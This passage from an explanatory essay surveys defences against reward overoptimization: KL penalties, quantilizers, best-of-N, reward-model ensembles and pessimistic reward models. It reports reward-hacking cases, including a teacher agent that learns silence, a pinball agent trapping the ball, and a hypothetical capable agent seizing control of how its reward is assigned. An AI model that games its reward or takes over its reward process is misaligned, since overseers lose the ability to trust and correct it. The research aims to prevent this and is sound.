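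The reward models they tested seem to be safe from the heavy-tailed failure. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, and giving the best one 1 percent of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by only 0.026. Still, they expect real errors to depend on quality, and they conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason RLHF has worked. A designer can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward, but that wouldn't help with C, whose score is only 0.9.

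### When the reference is only a prediction

So far the reference has been a policy the designers trust. For a language model, they trust something closer to the people who wrote the training text, but the reference is a model that predicts what those people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference between the people and the model can make the KL penalty ineffective.

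KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Good training makes the divergence from the humans to the predictor small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from the agent to the predictor small. Neither limits the divergence from the agent to the humans. Suppose humans never take a certain harmful action, but the predictor gives it a probability of 1 percent because it has too little data to exclude it. The divergence from the humans to the predictor is about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has no KL penalty, yet its divergence from the humans is infinite.

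New situations make this worse because a careful predictor that has never observed people in them has to leave many possibilities open, and the agent can choose whichever scores best. Cohen and colleagues add that the predictor should be especially slow to rule out simple behavior, and that pursuing reward is simple. A short program can describe it, even though carrying it out may take a lot of computation.

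They make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could be producing the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, and the weights then change as the data arrive. Let K(·) be the length of the shortest program that computes something. Their Theorem 1 concerns the moment when an event E happens for the first time. For any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy that achieves more than v while staying close to the predictor. By their proof, its KL divergence from the predictor, in bits, is less than

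Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ).

Here U is the agent's utility function, ξ is the probability the predictor assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant for pieces of code such as a search routine. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any program the predictor considers and write a twin. The twin behaves the same way until E happens, and after that it pursues reward.
2. The twin is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
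3. Both programs make the same predictions until E happens. No amount of earlier data can change the ratio between their weights.
4. When E happens, the twins therefore hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the predictor's total belief. Any sequence of actions has at least 2^−Δ times the probability under the predictor that it has under the reward-pursuing policy, so the KL divergence is at most Δ bits.

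If Δ were 20, the predictor would assign the switch to reward-seeking a probability of at least about one in a million. The agent's total KL divergence from the predictor over the rest of its life would then be at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats.

The amount of human data doesn't appear in the bound. More data can help only by including more of the simple events, so that the events that are still new take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They point to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Imitating the predictor adds no KL divergence, so the agent can also do that until something new happens and then use its whole KL budget.

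The theorem shows that such a policy exists and has a small KL divergence from the reference policy, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Solomonoff induction can't be computed, so the result applies to real models only by analogy. The result is alarming only if nearly maximal proxy reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a very capable agent, which might get the most reward by taking control of how people assign it.

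### A teacher who stops talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by the language model Mixtral. The agent's reward was a separate model's rating of how positive each student reply sounded. The untrained Mixtral model was also the reference policy. A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune, so they built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the conversation.

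The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tended to get a silent student and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used enough of it early on to establish mutual silence, after which each further empty message added very little KL divergence. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent used most of its budget trying to keep the conversation silent, but did so less reliably.

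In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the untrained model above the 10-nat agent 84.7 percent of the time and above the 20-nat agent 88.7 percent of the time. It rated the 10-nat agent above the 20-nat agent 82.3 percent of the time, so the looser budget produced worse teaching.

A KL budget of 10 nats roughly allows an agent to permanently adopt a behavior that the reference would show once in e^10, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who, like the agent, repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was closer to the predictor than to the people who produced the data, as their argument requires.

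They also doubled the length of the conversation without raising the total KL budget, which halved the average KL per token. The 10-nat agent sent empty messages about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent sent them more often. A small KL per token is therefore little reassurance for an agent that runs for a long time.

Silence is harmless compared with the failures the theorem is about. The experiment supports the claim that simple, unhuman behavior incurs only a small KL penalty when the reference policy is a predictor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the highest-scoring strategies are generally simple.

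### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to make the reference pessimistic. The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the human data instead of averaging over all of them. An explanation stays in the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every more plausible explanation. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any explanation in the set gives it.

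Suppose two explanations remain. Under one, the human would choose A with probability 0.9, B with 0.1 and C never. Under the other, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lower of its two probabilities, which is 0.7 for A, 0.1 for B and zero for C. These add up to 0.8, and with the remaining 0.2 probability it asks a human what to do.

By Theorem 4, any policy within a KL budget b of this imitator is also within b of the human demonstrator. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does, so a policy's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the human. Provided the true explanation was among the candidates from the start, the designers can make the probability that it stays in the set forever as close to 1 as they like by choosing a small enough α.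 While it stays in the set, the imitator gives zero probability to anything the human would never do, and so does any policy within the budget.

Requests for help become rarer over time, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. But nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate the set of explanations. Where mistakes could be catastrophic, they are reluctant to rely on this without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

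They also admit that keeping an agent from radically inhuman behavior could limit a superhuman agent, and they hope for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance." The theorem shows this limitation, since a successful pessimistic imitator excludes B along with C if the human would never choose B.

Readers made the same point in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One wrote that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can often judge results further from their experience than they can judge behavior. They might rightly reward an AI for curing malaria, even if they would never have thought of some of the steps. A third doubted that imitation is more limited than reward, since anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. The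 malaria example seems right for goals whose success is easy to recognize, but it assumes that the reward is reliable, and the KL penalty is meant for cases where it may not be.

### Other ways to measure distance

Limiting total variation distance can be much worse than limiting KL. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1, an agent could move 10 percent of its choices to an action the reference never takes, which a KL limit forbids. Cohen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that, under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the agent's expected utility, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. If the action the proxy scores highest is an exploit, the agent shifts as much probability to it as the limit allows.

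Laidlaw and colleagues instead propose a stricter measure, the chi-squared divergence. It averages the probability ratio minus 1, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. At β = 0.1, B and C each became 14.5 times as likely as under the reference. For each, the value being averaged is 2.7 under KL and 13.5 under chi-squared, so chi-squared penalizes large departures much more heavily.

They also compare how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there, whereas the usual penalty compares the actions the policies would take in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward favored saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference each time looked almost the same action by action, but over time it pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons agree for a chatbot that gives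 a single response, because that response doesn't lead to further situations, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

This version comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure each reward's improvement over the reference in its own standard deviations. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

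where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. If the bracket is positive, the true reward has gone up, even though nobody has observed it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can support a bound of this kind.

The guarantee requires r to be positive, but r is about −0.24 in the three-action example, so the score there doesn't qualify as a proxy under the paper's definition. If a fraction p of the reference policy's high-scoring actions were like B and the rest like C, r would be positive exactly when p exceeded 5/8. This is the same threshold that justified choosing a high-scoring novel action at random. The bound works because the correlation reflects how often high scores are deserved.

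Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in simulations where they could measure the true reward. The table gives the median over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL over actions | Chi-squared over states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
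| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, the agent did far worse than the reference every time. A KL penalty on actions prevented this but clearly improved on the reference only in traffic, while the chi-squared penalty did better in all three tasks. For a language model trained with RLHF, the choice of penalty made little difference: KL scored 16.81 and chi-squared 16.94, against 16.37 for the reference. A designer who can't see the true reward couldn't have picked the best penalty strength this way, although chi-squared also worked over a wider range of strengths.

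In the traffic and glucose tasks, the chi-squared agent got most of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic task, where the agent sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost, it got only about a ninth of that improvement. Much better policies existed, but the agent didn't find them under any of the penalties Laidlaw and colleagues tried.

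## The quantilizer view: cap how much more likely any action becomes

KL and chi-squared penalties limit an average, so a policy can still make a rare action vastly more likely if it changes little else. A quantilizer caps how much more likely each individual action can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

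A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which could be how likely a person is to take each action. For a chosen fraction q, it does the following:

1. It ranks the actions by proxy reward.
2. It goes down the ranking until the actions it has passed have a combined base probability of q. If the last action would push the total above q, only the part that fits counts.
3. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the base probability that counted.

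With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action that the base distribution ever produces.

### The bound and its proof

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An action entirely inside the top fraction q has Q(a) = D(a)/q, an action at the boundary has at most that, and any action below it has zero. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, which means the quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

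Now suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds its true reward, and that this is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ_a Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ_a (D(a)/q)c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

The expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. If people cause a certain disaster in one decision out of a million, a 0.01-quantilizer based on their behavior causes it in at most one out of 10,000. These limits hold even if the designers don't know which actions are dangerous.

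For the three actions in the earlier table, the results are as follows.

| q | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.606 | 0.598 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Only C has a hidden cost, 0.8, so the base distribution's expected cost is 0.008. The quantilizer's expected cost is 0.08 at q = 0.1 and 0.4 at q = 0.02, the maximum the bound allows in each case.

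The quantilizer can't tell B from C, but it picks them in the same proportion as the base distribution does. If people took B 1.5 percent of the time and C 0.5 percent, the 0.02-quantilizer would average 0.7, more than A. Quantilizing does better than A when more than five in eight of the high-scoring rare actions are like B, the same threshold as before.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

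Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a specific sense. Suppose the designers know only that hidden effects are costs and that these costs average at most k under the base distribution. In the worst case for any strategy, the whole cost falls on the action whose probability the strategy raises the most. If the strategy makes that action t times as likely, the expected cost is kt.

So a strategy can keep its worst-case cost at or below k/q only if it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely. A quantilizer gets the most proxy reward within that limit by giving the top actions as much probability as the cap allows. Its guaranteed true reward is its expected proxy reward minus k/q, and with the best choice of q, no other strategy can guarantee more.

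A strategy that takes actions the base distribution never produces has no guarantee, since those actions could be arbitrarily bad without affecting k. Carey points out that this can happen to agents that maximize a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to human demonstrations. If the range of actions is continuous, such an agent settles on a single action, which has zero probability under the base distribution.

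All of this assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful, or at least that any hidden benefits have a known limit. Carey proves that other rules are better under other assumptions.

### A cap and an average

In Kwa and colleagues' example of the KL penalty's weakness, a policy could make a rare response with a mistakenly huge score 100,000 times as likely while barely increasing the KL divergence. A 0.1-quantilizer makes that response at most 10 times as likely, so the response adds only about 0.001 to the expected proxy reward instead of 10.

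Capping every action's probability ratio at 1/q also limits KL divergence, because the average log-ratio then can't exceed log(1/q), which is 2.3 nats at q = 0.1. But a limit on KL divergence doesn't cap the ratio for individual actions.

The two methods also treat very high scores differently. If a bug raised C's proxy reward from 0.9 to 1.9, the KL-penalized policy with β = 0.1 would make C about 22,000 times as likely as B. The 0.02-quantilizer would still choose B half the time and C half the time, because it uses scores only to rank actions.

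This doesn't make a high score more informative, though. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that draws from the base distribution but accepts only actions whose proxy reward is above a threshold. Raising the threshold amounts to quantilizing with a smaller q. If the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails than it does, the expected true reward eventually falls back to the base average, because nearly all the top scores are errors. If the errors have light enough tails, stronger selection can keep raising the true reward, as a looser KL penalty does.

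### Best-of-N has the same kind of cap

Best-of-N can return a response only if at least one of its N draws produced it. The chance of that is at most N times the response's base probability, so N caps the increase in probability as 1/q does for a quantilizer. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) states this cap as a log-ratio of at most log N. It also shows that the KL divergence from the base policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.2 nats for N = 512.

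A cap of 512 is very loose for ordinary behavior. An action with a base probability of 1 percent can become at most 100 times as likely, because no probability exceeds 1. In the three-action example, best-of-512 almost always draws B or C. If it breaks ties at random, each becomes only 50 times as likely. The bound on the expected hidden cost is 512 × 0.008, or about 4.1, which is useless when rewards run from 0 to 1.

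Best-of-n sampling nearly reaches the cap for rare exploits. If the base model produces an exploit once in 10,000 responses and it outscores everything else, best-of-512 returns it about 5 percent of the time, which is 499 times as often and close to the cap of 512. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible responses. One is an exploit with the highest proxy reward, a true reward of only 0.1, and a base probability of 0.5 percent. The expected true reward rises from 0.31 with one draw to 0.68 with 8, but is only about 0.12 with 512 because the exploit is then selected 92 percent of the time.

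The possible benefit grows much more slowly than the cap. Yu and colleagues show that if true rewards are normally distributed, even a perfect judge choosing among N draws gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations. Going from 16 draws to 512 raises this limit from 2.4 to 3.5 standard deviations but makes the cap 32 times as large.

A designer who knows the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses can use a tighter bound. If that error is ε², the expected error after selection is at most √N × ε, or about 23ε at N = 512. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that growth with √N can occur, by constructing cases where best-of-512 falls short of the best policy by at least 3.8ε.

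### Three games with known exploits

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in which an ordinary maximizer of the proxy reward behaves in unintended ways. The base distribution was recorded human play. To build each quantilizer, Carey trained a neural network to imitate the fraction q of recorded runs with the highest proxy reward, with q ranging from 0.5 to 0.01.

| Task | Recorded runs | Proxy reward | True reward | What the proxy maximizer did |
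|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Length of the run plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the proxy maximizer in all three tasks. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of all the recorded runs, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

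This isn't what the theory would suggest. Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three tasks where the hidden effect can only be harmful. Hopper probably went well because people who leaned forward more also tended to hop better, so the top runs were good ones to copy. The amount of data may matter too, since the top 1 percent is 38 runs in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Carey also warns that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas these networks only approximate one from a sample of runs.

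### Objections to quantilizers

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where a trusted base distribution would come from, but they note that the designers only have to trust the distribution as a whole. If a large heap of apples contains one rotten apple, a random pick is probably safe even if nobody has inspected the heap.

But if the base distribution often produces an exploit, even a mild quantilizer can do badly. In another version of Wahi's example, the scorer overrates the most common response, which has a base probability of one half and a true reward of zero. A 0.5-quantilizer always gives that response, so it gets a true reward of zero, while imitation gets 0.31.

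Using human behavior as the base distribution would help, but in practice a model would have to predict that behavior, so Cohen and colleagues' objection to KL penalties applies here too. If the model wrongly gives a harmful action a 1 percent probability, a 0.1-quantilizer may take it 10 percent of the time.

Choosing q is also difficult. If the designers know the average hidden cost c of the base distribution and the expected cost r they are willing to accept, they can set q = c/r. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone would know how to estimate c or choose r. They also worry that lowering q will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In Wahi's first example, lowering q from 0.2 to 0.005 raises the expected proxy reward from 0.83 to a perfect 1 but reduces the true reward from 0.79 to 0.1.

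Sometimes the best setting is not to quantilize at all. In the three-action example, the guaranteed true reward is 0.6 − 0.002/q for any q of at least 0.02. This rises with q, so a designer who knew the average hidden cost would choose q = 1.

Some measurements of true reward would make the choice easier. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which stronger selection no longer raises the true reward. For best-of-N and some similar methods, it proves that the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, either a peak or a trough. A designer could look for it by measuring the true reward at several strengths.

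A quantilizer might also build another agent that maximizes the proxy reward. MIRI answers that if building such an agent is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it, however well the new agent would score. Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a successor.

Both points seem right. The cap limits how often the agent builds a maximizer but doesn't restrain the maximizer once it is built. And if the base distribution describes software engineers, building an optimizer may not be bizarre.

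### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short message?

According to the most dismissive objection, a quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect optimizer that has to describe its plan in about log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 10 bits for q = 1/1,000 and 20 bits for q = 1/1,000,000. Limiting a powerful AI system's output is an old safety proposal that many researchers already consider inadequate, so on this view quantilizers add nothing.

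Suppose a computer generates plans by running random programs. A plan that takes n bits to describe then makes up about 2^−n of the plans it generates, up to a constant factor. If q is somewhat smaller than that, every plan in the top q fraction scores at least as well as the best n-bit plan, so the quantilizer matches the optimizer.

Conversely, suppose a fixed pseudo-random procedure draws a list of plans from the base distribution. A plan from the top fraction q will probably appear within a small multiple of 1/q draws. Specifying its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits, plus a constant for describing the procedure. An optimizer with that many bits can therefore do as well as the quantilizer.

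This shows that the two agents can get similar proxy rewards, not that their hidden costs are similar. The optimizer may use its bits on a plan that the base distribution never produces, and then no cap applies. The first half of the argument also needs short programs to be common under the base distribution. They are common among random programs, but we shouldn't expect people to carry out each plan with a 20-bit description once in a million decisions.

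The objection is much stronger if the base distribution is the kind of predictor Cohen and colleagues studied, because that predictor does favor simple programs. If it assigns a switch to reward-seeking a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000,000 could make that switch every time.

### Many decisions in a row

The bound applies to a single choice, and MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely. It could instead quantilize once over complete plans, but Everitt and colleagues show that this can also fail, because choosing among plans at random provides no protection if many of them collect their reward from the same faulty state.

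They start with a simple case in which the agent can reach any state and stay there. It explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. Suppose at most m of the n states give false rewards and that high true rewards are common, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more. With the best choice of δ, which is 1 − √(m/n), the long-run regret per step is at most

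1 − (1 − √(m/n))².

If one state in a thousand is faulty, this is about 0.06. The ordinary agents they studied had a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions.

Making the random choice among states rather than actions matters. Suppose one action leads to a good state and a hundred actions lead to a faulty one with a slightly higher score. An agent that randomizes over actions nearly always ends up in the faulty state, while one that randomizes over the two states avoids it half the time.

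They tested this in a small gridworld with one faulty tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning and softmax are standard learning methods, and softmax chooses actions more randomly.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
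|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The quantilizers did better than both standard methods, in most cases by a wide margin, but their results varied a lot from run to run. With four goal tiles and δ = 0.8, the standard deviation was 0.32, because an agent that happened to pick the faulty tile stayed there. The formula's recommended δ for this grid is 0.8, which was the best of the three settings with four goal tiles and the worst with one. None of the grids had as many good tiles as the theorem assumes.

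In most tasks, an agent can't collect high reward by staying in one place. For these tasks, Everitt and colleagues define a general version of the quantilizer that samples among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. They present it only as a theoretical construction because it must first estimate the value of every possible policy. They speculate that a quantilizer in CoastRunners would give up about 20 percent of the observed reward to choose randomly among many ways of winning the race.

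Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control is more practical to compute. It assumes that the hidden cost adds up over the states the agent visits and averages at most η under the reference policy. It then chooses the policy π that maximizes

expected proxy reward − η × max_s Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s),

where Z_π(s) is how often π visits state s, with later visits counting less, and Z_σ(s) is the same for the reference policy σ. The second term is Taylor's worst case again, with the whole hidden cost in the state whose frequency has risen the most. Like Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty, it compares how often two policies reach each state.

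The best policy may have to choose at random, which an ordinary reward maximizer never needs to do. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an algorithm can find this policy exactly in polynomial time, so the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The algorithm only works when the effects of every action are known, so it doesn't yet cover an agent that is still learning how its environment works.

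## The reward-bound view: score each response by a cautious estimate

KL penalties and quantilizers limit how far an agent moves from a reference policy in any direction. Supporters of the reward-bound approach argue that a departure does harm only where the score is wrong, so they would rather leave the agent free to depart and lower the score wherever they have reason to doubt it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that a KL penalty doesn't directly address a reward model's errors, and they want the policy to leave the reference when they can be confident of an improvement.

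The cautious score is a lower confidence bound, so it needs a penalty that grows with doubt. Counting records won't work for a language model, which rarely writes the same long response twice. The designers need another measure of doubt, which should be larger for C (the exploit in the three-action example) than for B (the genuine improvement).

The measure doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose an agent takes whichever of B and C has the smaller penalty. It does better than an agent that stays with the familiar action A if it picks the improvement more than five times in eight, the same threshold as before. With a measure unrelated to quality, it would pick the improvement only half the time.

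### Scoring with several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. If R_i(y) is the score that model i gives to response y, they consider two cautious ways of combining the scores:

- the minimum, min_i R_i(y)
- the mean of the scores minus λ times their variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

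Eisenstein and colleagues use a similar rule that subtracts the standard deviation. The table shows the minimum and this rule applied to the three actions, with invented scores from five reward models.

| Action | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.85, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
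| C | 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

B and C have the same mean, but both cautious rules choose B because one of the five models overrates C much less than the others do. A single proxy reward can't provide information about this disagreement. If that model had also given C a score of 1, both rules would have chosen C.

Coste and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges and ensembles of five much smaller proxy models. In some tests they flipped a quarter of the gold model's preference labels, because human judges often disagree about that much. With best-of-N sampling from up to 12,500 responses, an ensemble raised the final gold score over a single reward model's by about 30 percent when the labels were clean and about 75 percent when they were noisy. The gold score never turned downward under either cautious rule, but it did fall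 under the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and performance suffered significantly. This supports the main claim of the approach, since a more cautious score let the policy move further without harm.

### Errors that every model shares

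An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members differ. To see how much they differ, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, and made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For the largest model size, accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

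Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses. Ensembles that combined different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles that varied only the later training, such as Coste and colleagues', but the additional pretraining made them much more expensive.

Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. In one case, all the models gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Training amplified such errors. Summaries became too short when the reward measured factual consistency and too wordy when it measured general quality, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

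*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains both the success and the failure. The KL-optimal policy it studies multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(R/β), up to normalization, so an error in R has an exponential effect. C's proxy reward is 0.8 too high, which multiplies C's weight by exp(8), or about 3,000, when β is 0.1, and by exp(4), or about 55, when β is 0.2.

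They prove that if the reward models' errors average out to zero, a policy trained on the mean of enough models approaches the policy trained on the true reward. For the three actions and β = 0.1, averaging enough models would reduce C's probability from 14.5 percent to almost zero. But if every model overrates C by 0.8, their mean does too, and C stays at 14.5 percent however many models the designers add.

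Yu and colleagues consider ensembles impractical because organizations typically train only one reward model per domain. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a version that needs less compute, in which one network has three separate output layers that each produce a score. This reduced the decline in gold reward, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that the three scores would share many errors because they come from the same underlying network.

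### Retraining the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

1. For each prompt in a batch, it draws 64 responses from a base policy and keeps the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. It compares that winner's score with the score of a response from the reference policy.
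3. It adjusts the reward model to shrink the gap between the two scores while still predicting the recorded human preferences.

In symbols, PET looks for the reward model r that minimizes

V_r(best-of-n) − V_r(reference) + βL(r),

where V_r is the average score r gives to a policy's responses and L(r) measures how badly r predicts the preferences. The best-of-n policy here chooses its responses using r itself. Lowering a score that the human comparisons support increases L(r), but lowering an unsupported score costs nothing. The reward model therefore becomes pessimistic mainly where the data leave it room to be.

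Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n with this reward model does nearly as well as best-of-n with any other, provided the comparisons cover the responses the other model would select. The possible shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. They measure coverage by how wrong a reward model could be about those responses relative to its error on the data. A response that nobody has written before can therefore count as covered if every reward model that fits the comparisons would score it about right.

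This theorem states the approach's goal precisely. If people consistently prefer clear summaries, an unusually clear one can keep its high score even if its wording is new. But the theorem assumes that human preferences reflect the true reward and that the network can represent that reward. If people also prefer summaries that sound confident, a confident but false summary can keep its high score too.

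In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize text. A larger language model then compared each summary with one written by a person. The table shows how often the larger model preferred the trained model's summary, and how far each policy had moved from the reference policy.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
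| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Removing the KL penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward model but improved the one trained on the pessimistic model. Xu and colleagues conclude that KL regularization is unnecessary with a pessimistic reward model and that it excludes good policies. The first claim fits the table well, since a policy can evidently move very far from the reference without becoming bad.

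There is weaker evidence that the distant policy is better. It moved about twelve times as far as the policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, but its win rate was 0.6 points higher. Averaged over two training runs, its win rate was 41.4 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for the other policy. In direct comparisons between the two policies' summaries, the judge preferred PET's 57.2 percent of the time. Against DPO, a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model, PET won only about 51 percent of the time.

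In a second task with a known true reward, the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The same language model produced the training preferences and rated the results. PET scored 98.3 in one run, but its average over two runs was 96.1, so the other run must have scored about 93.9. DPO averaged 95.0, and ordinary training with a KL penalty scored 91.8. Because the preferences came from the true reward, the task tests for errors caused by having too little data, but not for those caused by preferences that reward the wrong thing.

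Pessimistic retraining also improved best-of-n sampling in the summarization task, raising the win rate from 28.4 to 38.2 percent with 16 responses and from 34.2 to 36.8 percent with 128.

### Caution: a penalty for unfamiliar features

Yu and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and add a penalty when choosing among responses. They call the method caution because it reverses an older idea called curiosity. A curious agent gets extra reward for reaching states that a network predicts badly, since bad predictions suggest the agent hasn't seen such states before. Caution subtracts the prediction error instead of adding it.

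The method uses the reward model's internal features, which are the numbers that one of its layers produces when it reads a response. Yu and colleagues train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce these numbers for up to 5,000 typical responses. They generate the responses by giving GSM8K training problems to a small Llama model, and they don't need human ratings or correct answers. The predictor becomes accurate on responses like these and remains less accurate on others. The cautious score is

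R(y) − λ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²,

where T(y) stands for the reward model's features, P(y) for the predictor's guess and λ for the strength of the penalty. They first rescale the rewards and the prediction errors so that both have an average of zero and the same spread. Best-of-N then returns the response with the highest cautious score. Computing the penalty costs about as much as scoring the response in the first place.

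They tested three ways of choosing among N responses, with N up to 512. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512, both in percent.

| Task | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
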